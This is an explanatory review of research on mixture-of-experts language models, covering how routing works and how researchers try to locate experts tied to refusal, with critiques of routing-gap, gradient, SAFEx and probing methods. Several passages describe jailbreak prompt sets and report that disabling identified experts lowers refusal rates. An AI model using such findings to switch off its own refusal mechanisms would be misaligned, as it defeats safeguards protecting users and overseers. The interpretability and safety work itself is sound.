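# Safety-relevant and polysemantic experts in mixture-of-experts models, and why shared experts complicate targeted edits

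## How mixture-of-experts models work, and what "safety-relevant", "polysemantic" and "shared" mean

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) language model contains many parallel subnetworks, called experts, but uses only a few of them for each token (a word or word fragment, the unit the model reads and writes). A small learned function, called the router, selects which experts to use. Developers can therefore add parameters without a matching rise in computation per token. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) noted in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* that every top-ten model with a disclosed architecture on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard was an MoE.

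The router's choices are discrete and easy to record, so researchers can compare the experts that run on harmful requests with those that run on ordinary ones. They do this for three main reasons. An auditor who knew which experts a model's safety behaviour depends on could check how few there are and monitor them in use. A developer could repair or strengthen those experts and leave the rest alone, which is the aim of *SEAL* (Meng, Hindriks and colleagues, 2026). And if hazardous knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more transmissible, were stored in a few experts, someone could remove it there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, lists knowledge editing, steering and monitoring among the safety uses of such research. It also cautions that locating a mechanism, even with causal evidence,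 does not guarantee reliable control over the behaviour.

### From the feed-forward layer to the experts

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, represents each token as a list of numbers called the hidden state. The hidden state passes through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and the feed-forward part then works on each token separately. Both parts add their results to the hidden state instead of replacing it, so the final state is the sum of everything the layers contributed.

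The classic feed-forward part computes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where h is the hidden state. The matrix W₁ expands h into a longer list of intermediate values, called neurons. The function σ transforms each neuron separately, for example by setting negative values to zero, and the matrix W₂ maps the result back to the length of h. The vectors b₁ and b₂ are learned offsets.

An MoE layer puts N such feed-forward networks side by side, each with its own weights. Its output is

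y = Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x), summed over i = 1, …, N,

where x is the hidden state that enters the layer, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ(x) is the routing weight of that expert. To get the weights, the router multiplies x by a learned matrix, which yields one score per expert. It keeps the k highest scores (top-k selection) and turns them into weights. Every other expert has a weight of zero, and the model skips it.

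Take a layer of eight experts with two selected, and suppose that a token produces the scores 0.3, 2.0, −1.1, 0.8, 1.0, −0.4, 0.1 and 0.6. The two highest are 2.0 and 1.0, so the second and fifth experts run. Mixtral 8x7B, the open model that Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, introduced, applies a softmax to the selected scores only: it raises e to the power of each and divides by the total. Here that gives 7.39 and 2.72, hence weights of 0.73 and 0.27, and the layer's output is

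y = 0.73 E₂(x) + 0.27 E₅(x).

The model adds y to the hidden state, and the next layer's router computes its own scores. The next token may go to a different pair of experts. Some designs apply the softmax to all eight experts' scores before selecting two. The same two experts would still run, but with weights of 0.42 and 0.15.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) point out in *The Expert Strikes Back* that a selected expert may contribute little because its output vector can be close to zero. If E₂(x) were tiny in the example, the fifth expert would supply nearly the whole update despite its lower weight, but a count of selections would not show this.

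Experts in different layers are separate networks even when they have the same number, so most studies count layer–expert pairs. Mixtral has 32 layers of 8 experts, or 256 pairs. Each token uses 64 of these pairs, and 13 billion of the model's 47 billion parameters. Newer models have many more experts, each of them smaller. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers of 128 experts, or 6,144 pairs, of which a token uses 384 (Qwen Team, *Qwen3 Technical Report*, 2025). Its successor, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, selects 8 of 256 experts in each layer, according to *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026). The table compares these models with DeepSeekMoE 16B, an influential early design. Routing sparsity is the share of a layer's routed experts that run on each token, and a smaller share means sparser routing. The last column gives the number of experts that run on every token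 regardless of the router.

| Model | MoE layers | Routed experts per layer | Selected per token | Routing sparsity | Routed layer–expert pairs | Always-active experts per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 32 | 8 | 2 | 25% | 256 | 0 |
| DeepSeekMoE 16B | 27 | 64 | 6 | 9.4% | 1,728 | 2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 | 8 | 6.3% | 6,144 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 40 | 256 | 8 | 3.1% | 10,240 | 1 |

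### What Mixtral's developers found in 2024

Despite the name, an expert doesn't necessarily specialize in a subject. When Mixtral's developers released the model, they looked for such specialization by running text from The Pile, a large public collection, through it and measuring how the tokens spread over the eight experts in the first layer, a middle layer and the last. Scientific papers written in LaTeX (a typesetting language), biology abstracts and philosophy papers produced very similar distributions. The only exception was a set of synthetic mathematics problems, whose distribution differed slightly.

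Routing followed syntax more clearly. The word "self" in Python code often went to the same expert, as did "Question" in English, and code indentation always went to the same experts. Neighbouring tokens also tended to go to the same expert. In the middle layer, between 24% and 28% of tokens had the same first-choice expert as the token before them, compared with 12.5% expected by chance.

Jiang and colleagues called this a small analysis, and it covered one model with few, large experts. Results on newer models are less stark. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, studied six newer models and found that experts serve several subject areas but receive more text from the areas for which they have specialised neurons. Jiang and colleagues' 2024 study also compared only topics, not intent. Siddiky (2026), in *Safety-Oriented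 Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts*, examined intent, reasoning that routing might change with harmful intent even if it hardly changes with subject.

### Refusal and safety-relevant experts

A refusal is a reply in which the model declines to do what the user asked. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) sorts the reasons for refusal into four groups: the request is unsafe or against policy, it exceeds the model's capabilities, it lacks necessary information, or the model has misjudged a harmless request (over-refusal). Work on safety-relevant experts mostly concerns the first group.

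Declining a harmful request involves both recognising the harm and producing a refusal, and a model can do one without the other. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports an experiment with two directions, which are patterns of values that researchers can add to a model's hidden state. Adding the harmfulness direction led models to treat harmless instructions as harmful. Adding the refusal direction tended to make them refuse without reversing their internal judgement of whether the instruction was harmful. *SAFEx* (2025) similarly distinguishes a group of experts that detects harmful content in the input from another that controls the response.

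A safety-relevant expert is one whose use or output bears on either task. This standard is loose, because an expert can meet it if the router selects it more often for harmful prompts, even if no one has shown that refusals depend on it. The usual test of dependence is suppression, which keeps chosen experts from being used. Even if suppressing a set of experts reduces refusals, other mechanisms may also contribute. Barez and colleagues make the same point about directions: a direction can steer refusal successfully without capturing all of how the model represents it.

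### Polysemanticity and superposition

Researchers first used "polysemantic" to describe single neurons. Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic if it responds strongly to two distinct concepts and if changing those responses alters the model's behaviour on both. Such neurons are common, which makes it hard to say what any one neuron is for.

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network stores more features (properties of the input) than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this in very small networks, including one trained to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network gave one dimension to each of the two most important and dropped the other three. When the features were absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs whose members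 pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Superposition causes interference, because one active feature looks like faint activity in others, but features that rarely occur together rarely interfere. How far this applies to large language models remains an open question. Barez and colleagues still class superposition there as a hypothesis, and they cite evidence that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

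A polysemantic expert is one that responds to several unrelated concepts or performs several unrelated functions. An expert is much larger than a neuron (each one in Mixtral has 14,336 neurons), so it could be polysemantic without superposition, even if every neuron in it had a single meaning. In *DeepSeekMoE*, Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) offer a simpler explanation, which they call knowledge hybridity: if a layer has only 8 or 16 experts, each one receives tokens on very different subjects and has to store knowledge about all of them. Researchers disagree about how many experts are polysemantic.

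### Two meanings of "shared"

The literature uses "shared expert" in two senses. Siddiky calls a routed expert "shared" if its average score on harmful prompts is close to its average on benign ones, which includes most of Mixtral's 256 layer-expert pairs. This label describes how the expert is used, and it depends on the prompts and the cut-off the researcher chose. "Jointly used expert" is a clearer term for this sense.

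The other meaning comes from Dai and colleagues and describes how engineers build the model. In DeepSeekMoE some experts run on every token and the router has no say over them. The layer equation gains a second sum:

y = Σ Sⱼ(x) + Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x),

where the Sⱼ are the always-active experts, which carry no routing weight. The reasoning is that tokens sent to different experts still need some common knowledge. Without a common place for it, several routed experts would each learn the same material. Always-active experts can hold it once and leave the routed experts free to specialise. (The researchers credit an earlier prototype to Rajbhandari and colleagues in 2022, who had engineering reasons for it.)

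DeepSeekMoE pairs this with smaller experts. Selecting 2 experts from 16 allows 120 combinations. Splitting each expert into four and selecting 8 from 64 allows more than 4.4 billion, with the same amount of computation.

The DeepSeek team tested what the always-active expert contributed by switching it off in a model with 2 billion parameters and letting the router select one more routed expert in its place. The model's prediction error (loss) on The Pile rose from 1.808 to 2.414, worse than the 2.060 of an ordinary model with a tenth of the parameters and no router. The trained model therefore relied on that expert. But the team did not retrain the model after the change, so the test does not show that every MoE model needs such an expert. Qwen3, for example, has none.

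But many recent models have them. Meng and colleagues list DeepSeek's models from V2 to V4, Qwen3.5, Kimi-K2, Llama 4 and a Gemma 4 model from Google. In any of these models, "shared experts" could mean either kind.

### Use and content

Knowing whether an expert is jointly used doesn't tell us whether it is polysemantic, or vice versa, because joint use concerns which prompts use the expert and polysemanticity concerns its content. Herbst and colleagues give the example of an expert that closes brackets in LaTeX. A student typesetting a proof needs that operation, and so does someone who asks for a nerve agent synthesis with neatly formatted equations. The expert does only one thing, but its routing gap (its selection frequency on harmful prompts minus its frequency on benign ones) could well be near zero.

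The reverse can happen too. Suppose an expert handles both the names of poisons and informal slang, and a researcher's harmful prompts contain more of each. The expert would show a large routing gap and look like a safety specialist, although it performs two unrelated functions and neither is refusal. To find out what it does, a researcher has to examine the text on which it is active and the effect of its output. This is the only option for an always-active expert, because it runs on every token and a researcher therefore can't learn anything about its function from selection counts.

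The distinction matters for editing because changing only some of a polysemantic expert's neurons might remove one function and spare the other. This would not work for the bracket-closing expert, since harmful and benign prompts depend on the same operation.

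## Evidence from routing counts: which experts harmful and benign prompts use

It is easy to record which experts the router selects for harmful and benign prompts, but harder to narrow them down to a short list of safety-relevant experts. Researchers have ranked experts by how often the router selects them, by how strongly the model's loss responds to changes in the router's weights, and by whether they stay near the top of the ranking across repeated samples of prompts. None of these methods covers always-active experts.

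### Selection frequency and the routing gap

Siddiky ran ten harmful and ten benign prompts through Mixtral and recorded the two experts that the router selected for every token in each of the 32 layers. If A(l,e) is the number of times the router selected expert e in layer l, the expert's share of that layer's selections is

share(l,e) = A(l,e) / Σ A(l,j), summed over the eight experts j.

Siddiky averaged the shares over the ten prompts in each group, then subtracted the benign average from the harmful one to get the routing gap.

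Suppose a harmful prompt and a benign prompt have 100 tokens each. Mixtral selects two experts per token, so each layer's router makes 200 selections per prompt. If one expert receives 36 of them on the harmful prompt and 24 on the benign one, its shares are 0.18 and 0.12, a gap of 0.06. The expert ran on 36% of the harmful prompt's tokens and 24% of the benign prompt's, so in Mixtral a gap in shares is half the gap in selection frequency.

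The shares in a layer always add up to one, so the gaps add up to zero. If one expert gets a larger share on harmful prompts, other experts in the layer must have negative gaps and appear to lean benign, even if they have nothing to do with benign content. Every layer has the same total share, so the total can't show which layers matter. Siddiky instead compared layers by how unevenly each one distributed its selections.

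Siddiky sorted the 256 layer–expert pairs into classes using two cut-offs. A pair leaned harmful or benign if its gap was at least 0.05 in that direction and its average share in the favoured group was at least 0.08. With even routing, every share would be 0.125. Siddiky chose both values by inspecting the scores for cut-offs that isolated a small set of pairs with visibly large gaps, and called the result a heuristic filter. The cut-offs would not carry over to other models. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts per layer, an even share is 0.0078, and a gap of 0.05 would be more than six times that.

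### The gradient of the loss at the router

A frequently selected expert may still make little difference, so Siddiky also computed a gradient score. This score estimates how much the model's loss would change if the router's weights for that expert changed slightly. *Frequency Is Not Sensitivity* (Siddiky, Zhu and Dong, 2026) gives the full formula and applies it to five models.

The calculation starts with the loss on a prompt. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the actual one:

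L = −1/(T−1) · Σ log P(xₜ | earlier tokens), summed over t = 2, …, T,

where T is the number of tokens. In each layer the router has one row of d weights for each expert. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing such derivatives, gives the derivative of L with respect to every weight in the row. The expert's gradient score is the average size of these derivatives:

G = (1/d) · Σ |∂L/∂wᵢ|, summed over i = 1, …, d.

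As with frequency, the researchers average G over each group of prompts and take the difference. The model's weights stay as they were.

This score depends partly on frequency. The router's score for an expert on token t is sₜ = w · xₜ, where xₜ is the hidden state, so by the chain rule the gradient for the row is the sum over tokens of (∂L/∂sₜ) xₜ. Mixtral applies the softmax only to the scores it has selected, so ∂L/∂sₜ is zero for every token that doesn't use the expert. G therefore combines how often an expert runs with how much its weight matters when it does. Because G is based on a derivative at the current weights, it describes only very small changes. It doesn't cover removing an expert entirely, which is a large change and makes other experts run in its place.

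A greater limitation is that Siddiky and colleagues computed the loss on the user's prompt, formatted for chat, without a response. The gradient therefore measures how the router affects the model's prediction of the next word in the request, but a refusal happens in the reply. An expert that helps predict chemical vocabulary would have a large gradient gap if the harmful prompts contained more chemistry, whether or not it played any part in refusing. Siddiky and colleagues write that the score "is not a refusal objective". The gradient of the probability that the reply opens with typical refusal words would be more closely tied to refusal. Their score may still be a useful proxy, since in their tests suppressing experts with large gradient gaps usually reduced refusals more than suppressing experts with large routing gaps.

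### What the two scores picked out in Mixtral

The table gives Siddiky's results for Mixtral. The cut-offs for the gradient score were 0.0001 for both the gap and the average, again chosen by inspection.

| | Selection frequency | Router gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with no clear preference ("shared") | 216 | 245 |
| Pairs that lean benign | 22 | 6 |
| Pairs that lean harmful | 18 | 5 |
| Pairs in both groups' top ten | 3 | 8 |
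| Pairs that hold 80% of the total score (benign / harmful) | 176 / 174 | 94 / 92 |
| Layers where the score is most concentrated (numbered 0–31) | 8–15 | The last few, with a peak at 31 |

Most pairs show no clear preference by either score (84% by frequency and 96% by gradient). Harmful and benign prompts also have nearly the same overall distribution of selections. It took 176 pairs to make up 80% of all selections on benign prompts and 174 on harmful ones, compared with 205 if routing were perfectly even. The gradient is much more concentrated than the selections, but about equally so for both kinds of prompt.

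For the top-ten lists, Siddiky ranked the pairs by their average score in each group, without subtracting anything. Two random lists of ten from 256 pairs would share 0.4 pairs on average, so even the three that the frequency lists share are well above chance. The gradient lists share eight pairs, all in the last four layers, so the experts with the most influence on next-word prediction are largely the same for harmful and benign requests. An auditor who looked only at the harmful list could easily mistake them for safety experts.

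The two scores also differ across layers. Routing measured by frequency is most selective in layers 8 to 15. The highest gradient score in a layer rises from about 0.00005 in the first layer to 0.0048 in the last on benign prompts, and from 0.00003 to 0.0037 on harmful ones. Since the rise is similar in both groups, it probably reflects how the model predicts text in general rather than how it handles harm.

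It also affects the classification, because even the highest gradient in the first layer is only about half the cut-off of 0.0001, so no expert there could have counted as leaning either way. Some of the 245 pairs are in the no-preference class only because gradients in their layer are small. A cut-off set relative to each layer's average would avoid this.

### How many pairs would pass by chance

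With ten prompts per group, some pairs will show a gap of 0.05 even if the router treats harmful and benign prompts alike. The following calculation, which is not from Siddiky's paper, illustrates this under simple assumptions.

If routing were perfectly even, each token would select a given expert with probability 1/4. Each selection is half of the token's total, so with n independent tokens per group, the expert's share would have a standard deviation of √(3/(64n)) in each group, and the difference between the groups would have a standard deviation of √(3/(32n)). For n = 200, or 20 tokens per prompt, that is 0.022. A gap of 0.05 is 2.3 standard deviations from zero, and a normally distributed difference would exceed it in either direction about 2.1% of the time. About 5 of the 256 pairs would therefore pass by chance. The other cut-off hardly matters, because the average share of 0.125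 is well above 0.08. Siddiky found 40 pairs, many more than the 5 expected by chance.

But tokens in a prompt aren't independent. Mixtral's developers found that neighbouring tokens tend to go to the same expert, and ten prompts cover at most a handful of subjects, each affecting every token in its prompt. If the 200 tokens carried only as much information as 50 independent ones, the standard deviation would be 0.043, and about 63 pairs, a quarter of the total, would pass by chance. If they carried as much as about 75, chance would produce the 40 that Siddiky found.

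These figures are rough because real routing is uneven, but they show that a count of 40 isn't evidence that 40 pairs, or any, respond to harm. The largest gaps may well be real, but a fixed cut-off can't separate them from the rest. A better test would be to split the same 20 prompts randomly into two groups of ten, many times, and count how many pairs pass the cut-off each time. There are 184,756 possible splits, and each keeps a prompt's tokens together, so the test doesn't require guessing how many tokens are independent.

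The cut-off can also miss real differences. If an expert ran on 25% of benign tokens and 34% of harmful ones, the gap between its shares would be 0.045, so it would count as jointly used.

### Larger samples in five models

Siddiky and colleagues used 500 prompts per group and tested five models. The overlap remained with this larger sample, which removes most of the chance variation. When layer-expert pairs were ranked by frequency, the two groups' top-ten lists shared four pairs in Mixtral, six each in DeepSeekMoE and OLMoE (a small open model with 1,024 pairs), and seven each in Qwen3-30B-A3B and its predecessor Qwen1.5-MoE. Two random lists of ten from Qwen3's 6,144 pairs would almost never share even one.

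The researchers also compared the groups' full distributions using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap, and found values between 0.007 and 0.041. Heavy joint use is therefore not limited to Mixtral's few large experts. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Marbut, Wheeler and Olson, 2026) likewise found that most experts in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b were used about equally for harmful and harmless prompts. A few showed large differences, but this apparent concentration largely disappeared when the researchers counted all selected experts instead of only the top one.

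In all five models, harmful prompts used somewhat fewer experts than benign ones. The number of pairs that made up 90% of selections was smaller for harmful prompts, by 2% of the pool in Mixtral (about five pairs) and 7% in OLMoE (about 75). This may reflect the datasets rather than how the models handle harm. The harmful prompts all came from AdvBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and the benign ones from AEGIS 2.0, a dataset for training and testing safety filters. If the AdvBench prompts are more uniform in phrasing or subject, they will use fewer experts between them, whatever their intent.

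Results from Mixtral support this caution. In the study with ten prompts per group, harmful prompts spread their tokens over an effective 6.87 experts per layer, compared with 6.74 for benign prompts. This effective number is e raised to the power of the entropy, and it equals 8 when all eight experts are used equally. With 500 prompts from the two datasets, the order reversed, with 7.12 for harmful prompts and 7.20 for benign ones. Such small differences seem to depend on the choice of prompts.

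### Repeated samples and the two groups in *SAFEx*

*SAFEx* addresses the dependence on a particular sample. It uses three sets of prompts. The regular set contains plainly worded harmful requests from several benchmarks. The jailbreak set contains the same requests, rewritten to get past the model's safety training by paraphrasing, adversarial changes or misleading context. The benign set contains the same number of harmless requests.

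The procedure adapts stability selection, a statistical method for finding variables that remain important when the data change. For each set, the researchers

1. draw several samples of prompts from the set;
2. compute each expert's selection frequency in every sample, as the number of times the expert ran divided by the number of tokens;
3. list the N most frequently selected experts in every sample; and
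4. keep only the experts that appear in all the lists.

Intersecting the lists is a strict filter, so experts that rank highly only because of a few unusual prompts mostly drop out. As an illustration, if five samples are independent, an expert with a 50% chance of making each list would make all five 3% of the time, while one with a 99% chance would do so 95% of the time.

The model reliably uses the remaining experts a lot, but they aren't necessarily specific to harm. An expert that handles punctuation would pass more easily than almost any other. Repeated sampling also can't remove a bias in the whole set. If most harmful requests begin with an instruction to write something, the experts for that wording will appear in every sample.

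The step from frequent use to function comes afterwards, when the researchers compare the stable lists. They define

detection group = top(regular) ∩ top(jailbreak),
control group = top(regular) − top(jailbreak).

The detection group, which should recognise harmful content, consists of experts that the model uses heavily on harmful requests, both plain and rewritten as jailbreaks. The control group, which should produce the refusal, consists of experts that the model uses heavily on plain harmful requests but not on jailbreaks. The reasoning is that both forms contain harmful content, but the model often fails to refuse jailbreaks. The control group has 12 experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B, five each in Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeekMoE, and two in Mixtral. Disabling the 12 in Qwen3 lowered its refusal rate by 22 percentage points, so at least some of them affect refusals.

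Neither formula uses the benign list, although the researchers had computed it. The punctuation expert would be in all three lists, and its presence in both the regular and jailbreak lists would put it in the detection group. General-purpose experts can enter the control group too. For example, an expert that handles short, direct questions would rank high on regular and benign prompts but not on jailbreaks, which often wrap the request in a long story. The formula would then class it as a refusal expert. This is plausible because the paper reports that activation patterns on benign requests resemble those on regular harmful ones.

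The later version of *SAFEx*, for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, doesn't appear to change this. Its abstract names the two groups the Harmful Content Detection Group and the Harmful Response Control Group and describes their functions in the same way. According to the conference slides, the method computes its statistics across the regular and jailbreak sets. The slides mention the benign set only to report that activation varies between the three sets. Neither the abstract nor the slides describe a step that removes experts common to benign prompts, but they also omit the formulas, so the method may still include one.

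Subtracting the benign list would be easy, but it could remove a detector that also serves an ordinary function and is often active on benign text. Ranking experts by the routing gap instead of by frequency would be less drastic, because an expert could stay on the list if the router chose it clearly more often for harmful prompts than for benign ones.

Another problem with the control group is that its counts come from the model's responses, since the frequency formula in *SAFEx* divides by the number of generated tokens. Most responses to plain harmful requests are refusals (94% in Qwen3), while fewer than half of responses to jailbreaks are, so the two sets differ in their replies as well as their requests. An expert that specialises in wording apologies would run often whenever the model refuses, and it would enter the control group even if the decision to refuse were made elsewhere in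 the model.

### What the linear probes add

To check the detection group, the researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict from an expert's output whether a prompt is harmful. For each expert they averaged its output vector h over the tokens of the prompt and fitted

p(harmful) = σ(W · h + b),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and W and b are learned. They did the same for five randomly chosen experts from nearby positions and tested all the probes on separate prompts. Across the models in the paper, probes on the detection experts did better than probes on the random ones in accuracy, precision, recall and F1 score (a combination of precision and recall).

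This is stronger evidence than a routing count because it shows that the experts' outputs differ between harmful and benign prompts in a way a simple classifier can detect. But the difference may not be harmfulness. If the harmful prompts are about weapons and fraud and the benign ones are about cooking, a classifier that recognises only the subject will score well. The result also doesn't show that later layers use this information.

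The comparison group is also weak, because the detection experts are by definition among the most frequently selected in the model, and experts chosen at random usually are not. A rarely selected expert processes few tokens of a typical prompt and was trained on little such text, so its average output may be a poorer guide to any property of the prompt, not just harmfulness. Experts from the benign list that are selected equally often would have made a fairer comparison. If the detection experts still outperformed those, frequent selection could not explain the result.

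### Subject, wording and length

Harmful and benign prompts usually differ in more than intent, and any consistent difference can produce a gap. The least obvious difference is length. Chat models surround every prompt with the same formatting tokens, which make up a larger fraction of a short prompt than of a long one. Suppose the formatting takes up 10 tokens, the harmful prompts have 15 tokens of their own and the benign ones have 40. An expert that runs on every formatting token and nothing else would run on 40% of the tokens in the harmful group and 20% in the benign group. In Mixtral, the difference in length alone would then produce a gap of 0.10 in shares, twice Siddiky's cut-off.

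Prompt length can also distort the gradient score. The loss is averaged over tokens, and contributions from different tokens partly cancel when they point in different directions. Longer prompts allow more cancellation, so a group of longer prompts could have lower gradients for every expert.

The influence of a prompt's subject is easier to measure. *RARE* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) compares routing between prompts that share some properties and differ in others. The most relevant comparison pairs harmful requests from AdvBench with benign rewrites that keep the same sentence structure and, as far as possible, the same subject. For example, a request for a plan to hack into a government database became a request for a plan to protect one. The paper reports the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the routing distributions of the two prompts, averaged over tokens and layers. Other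 comparisons use coding tasks and translations between Cherokee and English, with and without a fixed opening text that induces the model to refuse.

| Comparison | Main difference | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Coding task with and without the refusal text | Expected response | 0.010 |
| Translation task with and without the refusal text | Expected response | 0.035 |
| Harmful request and its benign rewrite | Intent, some wording | 0.101 |
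| Two unrelated benign rewrites | Subject | 0.228 |
| Two unrelated harmful requests | Subject | 0.236 |
| Coding task and translation task | Task | 0.415 |
| Coding task and harmful request | Task and intent | 0.522 |
| Translation task and harmful request | Task and intent | 0.707 |

Routing differed less between a harmful request and its own benign rewrite than between two harmful requests. With unmatched benign prompts, the divergence was five to seven times that of the matched pairs. A study that compares harmful requests with unrelated benign ones will therefore find many experts with large gaps in use, but most of those gaps could come from the subject or the task. The unmatched prompts here were coding and Cherokee translation, which are extreme choices, and general questions would probably have given smaller figures.

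Even the figure for matched pairs may overstate the effect of intent, because the rewrites weren't always close to the originals. One pair compares a request about breaking up a marriage with one about courting a girl, which changes several words and arguably the subject. Even if two prompts differed by only one word, the routing of that word would itself produce a difference. No design can remove this effect entirely as long as the harm has to appear in the text.

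These divergences aren't comparable with the much smaller ones Siddiky and colleagues found. Zhang and colleagues compared individual prompts token by token, whereas Siddiky and colleagues first averaged over 500 prompts, which smooths out most differences in subject.

Matched pairs could also improve the search for individual experts. A researcher would compute each expert's gap within every pair and average over the pairs. An expert that responds to databases would run on both requests to hack one and requests to protect one, so its gap would be close to zero. Randomly swapping the harmful and benign labels within pairs would show how large a gap can arise by chance.

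Zhang and colleagues also tested whether refusing uses different experts from complying, which bears on the control group in *SAFEx*. They fed three models the same harmful request followed by either a refusal or a compliant answer, both written in advance, and compared the eight most heavily weighted experts in each layer. On average, 7.92 of the eight were the same in gpt-oss-20b, 7.84 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 7.18 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Refusals of two different requests had fewer experts in common, averaging 5.34, 5.79 and 6.71 respectively. The content of the request therefore affected routing more than whether the response was a refusal, even though refusals tend to use similar phrases. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a model can change its behaviour while mostly using the same experts.

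Even with an average this high, a few refusal experts could exist. In Qwen3, where refusing and complying share an average of 7.18 out of eight experts per layer, about 0.8 per layer differ, or some 39 over 48 layers. *SAFEx* identified a control group of only 12 experts in that model. Zhang and colleagues say that their results don't exclude experts associated with a behaviour.

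## Evidence from expert contents: does one expert do one thing?

Routing counts show when an expert runs, but not what it does. Researchers who have looked inside experts disagree about whether each one has a single function. Herbst and colleagues found that a short phrase can describe most of the experts they examined. Ye and colleagues call individual experts polysemantic and look for meaning in the sequence of experts that process a token across layers. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, argue that each expert specialises in several unrelated things.

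The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Herbst and colleagues looked mainly at neurons and at the text on which an expert's output is largest, while the other two groups studied how the router assigns tokens. An expert could appear to do one thing by one measure and several by the other. Whether an expert does only one thing affects what "safety expert" can mean, because refusals might depend on an expert that mostly does something else.

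### Toy models

One reason to expect clean experts comes from very small networks. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, adapted the toy models that Elhage and colleagues had used to study superposition. The input x is a list of n features, each of which is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The router selects one or more experts, and each of them compresses the input into m dimensions and then tries to restore it:

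h = Wx, x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Column i of W is the direction in which the expert stores feature i. Its length is about 1 if the expert stores the feature fully and 0 if it doesn't store it, so the columns' squared lengths add up to roughly the number of stored features. Dividing this sum by m, the number of dimensions, gives the features per dimension, and a value above 1 means superposition. Five features arranged as a pentagon in two dimensions would give 2.5.

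The researchers compared networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions in total. A dense network, which uses all 20 dimensions on every input, had the most features per dimension. The number fell when they divided the dimensions among four experts, and fell further with 10 and 20 experts. They attribute the drop to features being able to interfere only with other features in the same expert.

Chaudhari and colleagues attribute the effect to sparser routing, but this comparison doesn't isolate sparsity. The three MoEs activated 25%, 20% and 25% of their experts, so they differed mainly in the number and size of their experts. In another experiment, the researchers kept one expert active and raised the total from one to three. This made routing sparser and the features cleaner, but it also added parameters.

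The measure may also be flawed. The researchers calculate one figure for the whole MoE by taking a weighted sum over the experts and dividing it by k, the number selected. This is correct if the weights are the experts' probabilities of running, which add up to k. But the paper also describes them as average routing weights, which add up to 1. In that case, dividing by k would make the networks that select two and five experts look cleaner than they are. The four-expert network selects only one expert, so the division doesn't affect its advantage over the dense network.

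Chaudhari and colleagues use "monosemantic" only to mean that features don't overlap, so an expert that stored four unrelated features without interference would count as monosemantic even though it served four purposes. In a larger set of toy MoEs with ordinary random starting weights, 461 of 1,000 experts did not meet even this definition, because they had no feature free of interference. The toy features were also independent of each other, whereas features of real text come in groups. For example, a text with one medical term usually has others.

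### How many neurons a concept needs

Herbst and colleagues tested real models with k-sparse probing, which measures how many neurons a classifier needs to recognise a concept (here k is a number of neurons, not of experts). For a concept such as "this token is in the denominator of a fraction", they

1. collected 5,000 tokens, half of them examples of the concept, and recorded every neuron's value on each;
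2. computed aⱼ = |mean of hⱼ on examples − mean of hⱼ on other tokens| for each neuron j;
3. kept the k neurons with the largest aⱼ and fitted a logistic regression to them on three quarters of the tokens; and
4. measured the F1 score on the remaining quarter.

If one neuron is dedicated to the concept, the probe should do well with k = 1. If the network spreads the concept over many neurons, the probe should improve as k grows.

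The researchers tried values of k from 1 to 64 on six MoE models and six dense ones. They used 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 elements of LaTeX, 20 elements of code, and 10 simple properties of text, such as whether a token contains a digit. In the MoE models, a single neuron often did about as well as a larger set. Dense models did much worse with one neuron, and the gap narrowed as k grew. OLMoE also beat the dense OLMo-7B, which uses about seven times as many parameters per token. Among the MoEs, those with sparser routing scored higher. Mixtral, which selects 25% of its experts, did noticeably worse than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which selects 6%. But these two models also differ in other ways. For example, Mixtral's experts have about 19 times as many neurons as Qwen3's.

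Herbst and colleagues describe these scores as an upper bound, because they report only the best probe for each concept. That probe was chosen from 1,024 experts in OLMoE and from 32 layers in OLMo-7B. The highest of many noisy scores tends to exceed the highest of a few, even if the underlying quality is the same. The noise may be considerable, because each expert's probes used only the tokens the router sent to that expert. With even routing, an expert in Qwen3 would receive about 310 of the 5,000 tokens, which leaves fewer than 80 for the test.

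This filter could also inflate the scores directly. The researchers balanced the tokens before filtering them and don't report rebalancing them afterwards. If 95% of the tokens that reach an expert are examples of the concept, a probe that always predicts "yes" would have an F1 score of 0.97, compared with 0.67 on the balanced sample for a dense layer. The neuron's score would then partly reflect the router's sorting, and more so in models with sparser routing if their routers sort more finely. Balancing each expert's own sample would show how much of the gap remains.

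Even without these problems, the result would show that most of the concepts have a dedicated neuron somewhere in the model, not that most neurons or experts have one meaning. The probes test one concept at a time, so a neuron that responds to both denominators and river names would pass the test for denominators as long as the LaTeX samples mention few rivers.

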